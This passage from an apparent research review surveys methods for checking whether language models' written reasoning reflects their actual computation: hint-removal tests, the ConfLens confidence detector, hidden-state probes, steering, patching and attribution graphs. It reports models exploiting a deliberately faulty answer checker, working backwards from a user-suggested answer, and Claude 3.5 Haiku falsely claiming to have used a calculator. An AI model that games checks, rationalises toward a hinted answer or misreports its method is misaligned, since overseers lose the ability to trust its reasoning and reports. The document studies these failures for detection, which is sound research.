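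The study then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers up to that point left 61% of answers unchanged, while changing 20% of the later numbers left 95% unchanged. Changes to the later numbers were less disruptive because the model still had the unaltered first part in its input. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the later text had some effect.

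### Removing a hint or loophole

Researchers can also plant an outside source for the answer and then take it away. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define shortcut reasoning by this test. A trace counts as a shortcut if its answer passes the check when a hint or loophole is present but fails when it is removed. It counts as faithful if the model passes without relying on the hint or loophole. The study has three settings:

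- **Explicit hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular value, which is the correct one.
- **Implicit hint.** The team trains the model by reinforcement learning on prompts that contain the answer without saying so. In mathematics, the answer appears as the question's number. In coding, the solution appears at the start of the prompt.
- **Reward bias.** The team trains the model with a faulty checker. Besides correct answers, it accepts any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any solution containing a "2" in coding.

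Their detector, ConfLens, interrupts the trace after each step and forces the model to start its answer. It then measures confidence from the probability p_i of each possible next token:

confidence = Σ p_i log p_i.

ConfLens plots the model's confidence over the trace and uses the area under the curve as its score, so a model that is confident early scores high. Confidence is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and −0.69 when it is evenly split between two. ConfLens needs no trained probe because it uses the model's own output probabilities.

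The team compared ConfLens with TRACE, which samples eight answers at each interruption, and with GPT-4o reading the whole trace. The table gives ranges over three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of shortcuts caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Setting | ConfLens AUROC | TRACE AUROC | ConfLens F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
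| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Coding, explicit hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Coding, implicit hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Coding, reward bias | 0.70–0.77 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

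Early confidence is thus a useful warning sign in these settings, especially in mathematics. Question difficulty probably does not explain the results with hints, because the shortcut cases there are questions the model gets wrong without a hint, and their difficulty should make it less confident at first.

The reward-bias results are harder to interpret because removing the loophole means rechecking the same answer with a correct checker. Every wrong answer that the faulty checker accepts therefore counts as a shortcut, even if it is an accidental error that gives a multiple of 5. If a model guesses 20 to exploit the loophole and 20 is correct, the trace counts as faithful.

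Reasoning can be sound even when the answer depends on a hint. Suppose someone tells a model that 7 is a root of a cubic equation, and the model substitutes 7 and gets zero. The model might have failed without the hint, so the trace would count as a shortcut, but the substitution proves that 7 is a root. Other traces that depend on a hint are unsound. For example, attribution graphs have shown a model working backwards from a suggested answer.

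In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied a similar test to hidden states. They added hints pointing to each option of multiple-choice questions and kept traces that did not mention the hint. A response was "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it chose that option with or without the hint, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. Nonlinear probes applied before the trace began separated motivated responses from the other two kinds with average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

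At the end of the trace, probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5 nano did from the text. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace and 95% near the end. Its accuracy was close to chance in the middle, so a probe used only there would have missed the hint's influence.

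### Answers that models compute while writing

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found that on small arithmetic problems the model computes the answer while writing its reasoning, the opposite of pre-commitment. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", for which the model first writes B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5 = 6. All values are single digits. The team trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others that shared no arithmetic expressions with the training set.

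Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, before the trace began, the best probe identified the final answer in only 18 to 26% of these problems and the intermediate value B in 29 to 67%. Once the models were writing, the best probes reached at least 93% for both values. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern on four other problem types. It usually computed a value shortly before writing it, and its hidden states never clearly revealed the value of a variable that the problem did not need.

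The team then patched activations from one problem into another. In Qwen 2.5 7B, patching the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. The most recent steps that contained the needed value had the strongest influence.

The team kept the written text fixed during these tests, so the model could still read "A = 1 + 5" after they patched the question and did not need an earlier answer. The result shows that the model used its trace to answer, but not whether early hidden states had shaped that trace, which Kudo and colleagues do not address.

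Two other studies found that answers form late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B after the first reasoning step on grade-school word problems. At that point, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the answer a model gave when interrupted usually became consistently correct only near the end of the trace.

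These findings are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues. As Kudo and colleagues point out, a model can answer questions about sport from knowledge it already has, and the early probe was much weaker on logical deduction, which requires several steps. The evidence that a model commits to an answer before writing its reasoning is strongest for recall and quick judgements, while the evidence that it computes the answer as it writes is strongest for short calculations with several dependent steps. Neither result covers long proofs or programming tasks.

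### When an early answer is sound

A model that can solve a problem in one pass doesn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer. For example, it may reduce 6/8 to 3/4 by a procedure that works for every fraction in the stated class, and then write out the division by 2. A probe could detect 3/4 in the model's internal representations before the first written step, and deleting the steps would not change the answer. Both the computation and the written reasoning are sound in this case, even though the written reasoning did not produce the answer.

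The timing of a model's answer cannot show whether its method is correct. If a model strikes out the 6s in 16/64 as it writes, its answer depends entirely on the trace, but the method is still wrong. A detector based on early confidence could also raise false alarms on easy questions. The ConfLens tests in mathematics used only challenging questions, so they do not show how often this would happen.

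Sometimes an early answer does seem to cause the error. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 attempts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it reason at length barely helped. In one trace, it weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly considered where the car might be but never settled that question.

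Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 10 of the 16 attempts where the model went on to recommend walking, but also in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, it reported "walk" in 4 of 23 cases. The samples are small, and the oracle's answers depended on how the question was worded. When Jo tested it on hidden states that included the start of a "walk" recommendation, one wording recovered "walk" in 2 of 16 cases and another in 11. If the oracle was right, the model initially favoured walking and occasionally corrected itself.

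Changing the question is a more direct way to test the procedure behind an early answer. If the user is going to the car wash only to meet a friend, walking becomes sensible. A model that correctly accounts for where the car must be should change its recommendation, whether it settles on the answer before writing the trace or during it.

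## Using the signal to locate, select and repair

A developer may want to use a probe to find the step where an attempt went wrong, choose a better attempt from several, or change the hidden states so that the model gets the answer right. A probe can be good at predicting when a model will answer incorrectly and still be little help with any of these tasks.

### Which failures a probe catches

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorts wrong attempts by when the model lost its chance of a correct answer. The team ran Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems and divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. They had the model generate 8 or 16 continuations from the start of each trace and from about every second step after that. The rollout rate at a step is the share of continuations from that step that reached the correct answer. The best reachable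 value at a step is the highest rollout rate from that step to the end of the trace.

The team treats a value of 0.1 or less as no realistic chance of success, which gives three types of failure:

- **Capability gap.** The best reachable value is 0.1 or less from the start.
- **Derailed trace** (a "PIT" in the paper). The best reachable value starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less partway through. The decisive step is the one where it falls.
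- **Near miss.** The best reachable value stays above 0.1 throughout, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer.

For example, three wrong attempts might have the following rollout rates, with best reachable values in brackets:

| Attempt | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | Capability gap |
| B | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.25 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | Derailed at step 6 |
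| C | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.25) | Near miss |

The definition takes later steps into account because an attempt can recover. In Attempt C, the rollout rate falls to 0 at step 4, but the model then returns to a promising line of reasoning. Among the 8B model's wrong attempts, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were derailed and 9% were near misses.

These types describe the chance of reaching the right answer, not the validity of the steps, so a continuation that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument counts as a success. A capability gap means only that the sampled continuations failed, and each was limited to 4,096 tokens.

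The main probe in the study is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two layers at each step and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline using eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was statistically clear, but smaller than the 0.05 margin the team had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

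The probe missed some types of wrong answer more often than others. The team counted a wrong answer as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the 8B model, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of derailed traces and 47% of near misses. About 83% of the model's attempts were correct, so a calibrated probe will score most attempts above 50%, and high miss rates are unsurprising at this cut-off. The difference between types is more informative. After the team controlled for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the best reachable value at the start, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss derailed traces than near misses. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points, below the preset minimum of 8.

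One possible explanation is that a model's hidden states are much alike once it has settled on an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In a near miss, the outcome is still undecided. If this explanation is correct, the probe would be least useful for the failures where the model is most committed to its mistake.

However, a probe with a different training design reversed the pattern. It read the same two layers, but for wrong attempts its training target was the rollout rate at each step instead of the final result. The table shows how often each probe gave a random derailed trace a higher score than a random near miss:

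| Model | Trained on final answers | Trained on rollout rates for wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 40% |

The new target probably explains much of this, because near misses, unlike derailed traces, still have a rollout rate above 0.1 at their last tested step. It may not be the only cause, since the two probes also differ in which steps they can process together, how they weight those steps and how long they were trained. Either way, both rankings can be obtained from the hidden states, and a probe's ranking of failures depends on its training as well as on the model.

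Distinguishing capability gaps from derailed traces would help a developer decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. Neither probe was built to do this, so the team used transcoder features from six layers. They added up each feature's activity over one finished wrong attempt, recorded whether the total was unusually high, compressed the result to 256 numbers and trained a linear classifier on them. For the 8B model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines that used the question, the trace text, trace lengths and the model's token probabilities. This gain of 0.055 met the preset margin, but the 4B model's gain of 0.049 fell just short.

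The same method applied to ordinary hidden states scored 0.646 at 8B, below the best baseline. The transcoders may have made useful information easier to read, but they also supplied at least 40 times as many inputs. The team did not test a random encoding of the same size, which would have shown whether the learned features mattered. The classifier also works only on an attempt already known to be wrong.

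### Finding the decisive step

The decisive step usually comes late, about 70 to 75% of the way through a derailed trace. A simple rule can exploit this using only the trace's length, by always guessing the same relative position. If the best position is 75%, for example, the rule guesses step 15 in a trace whose last step is 20.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared this length rule with a probe trained directly to point to the decisive step in a finished trace. On 2,289 derailed traces from the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the target 46.3% of the time and the length rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the team tested only a probe that estimates rollout rates, which scored 43% against 50% for the rule.

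The average of five of the pointing probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. An average of probes trained with a different weighting gave a smaller gain, and its interval included zero. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the decisive step that the length of the trace does not provide.

Two problems could have hidden a stronger signal. An error in aligning padded text made the probes read some hidden states from positions that were too early. In about half the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels were also noisy, since 8 or 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. The team suspects the noisy labels mattered more. A search that sampled continuations found the target within two steps in 80% of cases, but that figure isn't comparable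 with the probe's because the same samples had defined the target.

Invalid steps seem easier to detect. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, trained probes with fewer than 10 million parameters on about 32,000 traces in which a language model had labelled each step as correct or incorrect. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect and chance is about the share of steps that are wrong. For Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, the table compares a probe on hidden states with the process reward model that did best overall:

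| Test | Random scores | Hidden-state probe | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Formal-style proofs (ProofNet) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Average of five planning and question-answering tests | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The process reward model has 7 billion parameters and reads only text, which makes it a much stronger text baseline than most in this literature. The probe roughly matched it on mathematics and did better on planning and general questions, which neither had been trained on.

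This result is compatible with the failure to find the decisive step. A model can later correct an invalid step, so the first one may do no lasting harm, and a valid but unhelpful step can lead to a dead end. Whether a step is invalid also depends only on the text up to that point, while whether it is decisive depends on what the model could still do afterwards.

The labels in *ReProbe* came from language models that had seen the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 judged the test set and agreed with human labels 90 to 95% of the time. In physics experiments by Yeadon and colleagues, knowing the answer helped checkers find errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped with flawed solutions that reached the right one. A probe could therefore score well on these labels and still miss many invalid arguments that reach a correct answer.

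### Choosing among several attempts

A correctness probe can be used for best-of-N selection, in which the model attempts a question N times, the probe scores each attempt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that one probe was poor at selecting attempts, even though it seemed excellent at detecting errors.

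One study had models solve 100 problems from MATH-500, once each, and trained a linear probe on each model's hidden state at the last token. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. Comparing five sampled answers scored 0.82, and the model's own stated confidence scored 0.67. The probes for four other models had lower held-out AUROCs, ranging from 0.72 to 0.85.

The team also reports that a probe using only the hidden state at the end of the first step reached 0.79, while a word-frequency classifier on that step's text reached 0.59. They interpret the gap as evidence that the model detects its errors but conceals them. The gap could instead come from question difficulty, because the hidden state also carries information about the question, which the text classifier apparently was not given. A fair text baseline would use both the question and the first step.

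The AUROCs are also inconsistent. A table based on 89 traces gives the same 3B model a full-trace AUROC of 0.80, not 0.95, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some labels may also be unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B answered only 33% of the training problems correctly, compared with 53% for the 3B model and 65% for the 14B model. The paper lists a 512-token limit for written reasoning, so some attempts may have been marked wrong because they were unfinished. A probe at the last token could easily distinguish finished solutions from unfinished ones.

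When Yuan and colleagues used the probe for selection, it did little better than chance and usually worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The last column shows how often at least one attempt was correct:

| Model | Attempts | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
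| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 70% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The AUROC of 0.95 was measured across attempts at different questions, but selection requires comparing attempts at the same question. The team tested such comparisons on 50 questions with five attempts each. For the 3B model, only 18 questions had both correct and wrong attempts. The average error score was 0.28 for the correct attempts and 0.48 for the wrong ones. Given the spread of the scores, that corresponds to a within-question AUROC of roughly 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores barely differed, at 0.45 and 0.50.

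Using a probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.65 to choose between attempts improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose a model attempts each question twice, and on a third of the questions one attempt is right and the other wrong. The choice matters only on those questions. A random choice gets half of them right and the probe gets 65%, which adds 5 percentage points to overall accuracy. With more attempts, a majority vote can do better because correct attempts give the same answer, while wrong attempts often give different ones.

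Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found the same pattern with far more data. They trained a linear probe for Qwen3-14B on 10,000 trivia questions and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Its scores were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but they mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The within-question AUROC was 0.65, and choosing the highest-scoring attempt nearly tied with majority voting.

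### Training a probe to compare attempts

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a hidden-state scorer specifically for selection. It reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, passes the sequence through a transformer with about 2 million parameters, and gives the attempt a single score. For each training question, the model made 64 attempts. For every pair of a correct attempt with score s_c and a wrong attempt with score s_w, the loss is

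log(1 + e^(−(s_c − s_w))).

The loss is 0.31 if the correct attempt scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a question doesn't change it. A scorer that uses only question difficulty gives both attempts in a pair the same score, so its loss is 0.69, the same as if it gave every attempt the same score.

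Li and Zhu tested the method on four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and four mathematics benchmarks, using it to choose the best of eight attempts. It matched or beat a text-based scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters did better on the harder benchmarks but required far more computation.

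The gains over simpler methods were small. Li and Zhu also selected attempts by measures such as length, number of steps and the model's confidence in its tokens. The hidden-state scorer beat the best of these in 12 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, with an average advantage of about 0.6 percentage points. This comparison favours the simple measures, because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

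The apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues mostly disappears when the two studies are set side by side:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Li and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for selection | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Qwen3 1.7B to 14B, and three Llama models |
| Training attempts | 1 for each of 100 questions | 64 for each of 20 to 500 questions |
| Training goal | Predict whether an attempt is correct | Rank correct above wrong attempts at the same question |
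| Input | Last token | End of every step |
| Within-question AUROC | About 0.65 for the 3B model | 0.54 to 0.72 for Qwen3 without thinking mode |
| Compared with majority vote | 13 points worse for the 3B model with 12 attempts | Not tested |

The within-question signals are similar in strength. Li and Zhu compare their scorer with a single attempt and with other scorers, while Yuan and colleagues compare theirs with a majority vote. A scorer could do better than a single attempt and still do worse than a majority vote, so both sets of results can be true.

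The training method explains only part of any difference. When Li and Zhu replaced the ranking loss with ordinary correctness labels, within-question AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on grade-school problems and from 0.62 to 0.59 on MATH-500. The training data for both versions included 64 attempts per question, and so many cases with the same difficulty but different outcomes. Nobody has trained both scorers on the same model and data with different numbers of attempts, so the effect of sampling remains uncertain.

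The strongest within-question result came from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before writing a final solution. The scorer's AUROC rose from 0.67 when it used the whole trace to 0.88 when it used only the final solution. Hidden states during the earlier reasoning may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects. Yet accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%, perhaps because few questions still had both correct and wrong attempts.

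Both scorers learned from final answers, so neither had a reason to prefer a sound attempt to an unsound one with the same answer.

### Trying to repair the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the error signal to improve answers. They first steered the model away from errors. With w as the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, they replaced each hidden state h during generation with

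h − α(h·w)w.

At α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along w. At α = 2 it reverses that part, and at α = 8 it also makes the reversed part seven times as large. The 3B model's accuracy started at 53%, rose to between 55% and 56% for α up to 5, and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy started at 60% and peaked at 64% at α = 8. The paper doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of questions for this test. Even with 200 questions, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 3.5 percentage points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

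A probe's weights may also be a poor steering direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a linear classifier uses some of its weights to cancel noise. Suppose an error raises the first entry of a hidden state by 1, and random noise shifts the first and second entries equally. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But correct and wrong attempts differ on average only in the first entry, so steering along the probe's weights would needlessly change the second.

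Self-correction did not help either. When Yuan and colleagues asked the models to review every solution, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision brought accuracy back to where it started. Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong added just 1 point. Since even perfect error detection gained almost nothing, this test measures the models' ability to revise their work more than it measures the probe.

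The final test used activation patching. Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and inserted hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of the correct trace's states | 52% | 20% |
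| Mix in 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates the quality of the reasoning but does not influence it. The table doesn't establish this, and one result suggests the opposite, since subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The paper doesn't state the sample sizes, but the percentages would fit 23 questions for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. If so, the increase amounts to two questions, too few to show whether the edit worked.

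The collapse in accuracy after mixing hidden states is also hard to interpret. A hidden state contains the current word, its place in the sentence and any partial results, as well as anything related to errors, so a state from one calculation may make no sense in another. The paper describes no control in which the inserted states came from another wrong trace or from an unrelated position. If such patches also reduced accuracy to zero, the collapse would reflect general disruption and would not be evidence about the error signal. Even a clear finding of no effect at one layer would not rule out copies of the signal elsewhere.

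Patching can produce correct answers in other settings. When Mehrafarin and Konstas patched states from written traces into immediate-answer runs, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer, on average over 25 tasks. They then built a direction for each question by averaging its successful states and subtracting half the average of its unsuccessful ones, and rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point along it:

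| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Immediate-answer prompt with question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Immediate-answer prompt with average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

These directions influence the answer, but they can't be used to repair unknown mistakes because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to sort the states. A direction may therefore simply carry that answer. The failure of the task averages fits this explanation, since different questions have different answers. Still, the result shows that one failed patching experiment can't rule out that hidden states play a causal role in reasoning.

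Other attempts at repair have also had mixed results. Jan Kirin tried to use the correctness signal in Ouro to improve generation and failed, but other researchers corrected an arithmetic error by changing a single feature.

### Readable before steerable

A direction may become readable long before it can influence a model's output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this during training in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. The study covers six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages between step 1,000 and step 143,000. On four kinds of task, Xun measured three things:

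- how well a linear probe could read the correct answer from a hidden state
- how well the model's own output scores indicated that answer
- whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state raised the score of the correct answer more than adding random directions of the same length did

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The output's AUROC rose much more slowly; for the 12B model, it went from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. It made the correct answer less likely in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and more likely in one, the 12B model at step 8,000. About two of the 48 tests would cross the study's threshold by chance, so the single positive result could easily be noise.

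The near-perfect probes at step 1,000 should be interpreted cautiously because the 12B model could barely answer the questions at that stage. The probe may have been detecting a cue in the prompt that the model had not learned to use. If so, there would be no reason to expect the probe's direction to control the answer.

The steering test was also narrow, because Xun changed the hidden state at one location and used tasks that depend on simple contrasts between answers. Stronger edits along the same direction had no more effect, but edits at several locations or along directions chosen for their effect might have worked. The measurements were noisiest for the largest models. In the 6.9B and 12B models, random directions typically shifted the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest shift from a probe's direction in a model of any size was 0.016. A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models showed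 the same pattern, but Xun considers that evidence weak.

A model can learn a behavior before steering can effectively elicit it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tested steering the model CrystalCoder toward angry responses. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, even though the model could already express anger before then. After that point, the effect rose sharply.

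Steering can also work where probing fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites work by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector steered the output even though three methods, including a nonlinear probe, failed to read the answer from the hidden states. Researchers who choose steering directions only by how well a probe reads them would miss such cases.

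## Tracing the computation with circuits

In circuit analysis, researchers follow a model's computation from input to output to try to identify the procedure that produced an answer, which probes and steering cannot reveal. For example, one model might simplify 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, while another strikes out the 6s. A probe might detect the answer 1/4 equally well in both models.

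### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs by extending an earlier method from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest one had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
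2. Run the model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The substitute then gives the same output as the original model on that prompt.
3. Trace influence backwards from the output token to earlier features and finally to the input tokens.
4. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
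5. Label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
6. Test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between features linear. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a target receives input from a feature with activity 2 and weight 0.6, and from another with activity 1 and weight −0.2. The connections are 1.2 and −0.2, so the target's total input is 1.0.

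Pruning also has to account for each node's indirect influence on the output. The method takes the absolute value of every connection and scales these values so that each node's inputs sum to 1. It then multiplies the values along each path and adds the products. If X supplies 0.7 of the output's input, and U supplies 0.9 of X's input, then U's influence through X is 0.63. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

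The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until interventions support it. It also can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

### Parallel paths in a simple sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One of the clearest cases was 36 + 59, which the model computes along parallel paths:

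- An approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The two results combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activity of selected features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the approximate path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't quite fit this pattern because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

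The features that combine two digits work like entries in an addition table. A transcoder needs them because each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If a "sum is 5" feature read both numbers directly, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But its inputs for those two sums add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also be active for at least one of those, though neither equals 5. An intermediate layer of table entries avoids this problem.

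The model reuses these entries outside arithmetic. The entry for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that the entry is part of a general addition procedure, not just a memorized answer to one sum.

Haiku's method can be sound even though it differs from school arithmetic. If the approximate path's estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, only one number within 4 of the estimate has the correct last digit, so the combined procedure is exact. If the estimate is sometimes further off, the procedure will make mistakes. Its soundness therefore depends on an error bound over the whole class of sums, which a graph for 36 + 59 cannot establish.

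### Calculating and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the model's written steps with its internal ones. In one problem, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written work implied. When the team varied the answer suggested by the user, the model still calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct final answer.

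Another problem required cos(23423), which the model can't calculate directly. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The final answer was 5 times the cosine, and the graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to arrive at the new one.

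The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. A check of this value alone might miss that the model had derived it from the conclusion it was meant to support.

When the user gave no suggestion, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess. The lack of a visible calculation is weaker evidence than the backwards path, because the graph could have missed part of the computation.

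The researchers already suspected what they would find when they chose these prompts, which made their task easier than checking an unfamiliar trace. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could support an automatic classifier.

### Classifying steps by their graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a related classifier called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV makes an attribution graph for each written step, summarises the graph as a list of numbers, and uses those numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Boolean expressions (built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K word problems.

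A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled each step as correct or incorrect, with access to the correct answer. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, the team also had the original model write what remained of the expression after each step, and a program checked whether this had the same value as the original expression. The team kept only steps on which the judge and the program agreed, and discarded everything after the first error in a trace.

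On about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, human annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time and with the judge 84% of the time. Because most steps are correct, much of this agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42 between annotators and 0.26 between annotators and the judge. The final data exclude steps after the first error, where most of the disagreements occurred.

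The agreement rule also removes some of the most informative cases. Suppose a model rewrites "true or (false and true)" as "(true or false) and true". This regrouping is invalid, but both expressions are true. The program would accept the step and a good judge would reject it, so the step would be left out of the dataset because they disagree. The labels therefore provide little information about invalid steps that preserve the right value.

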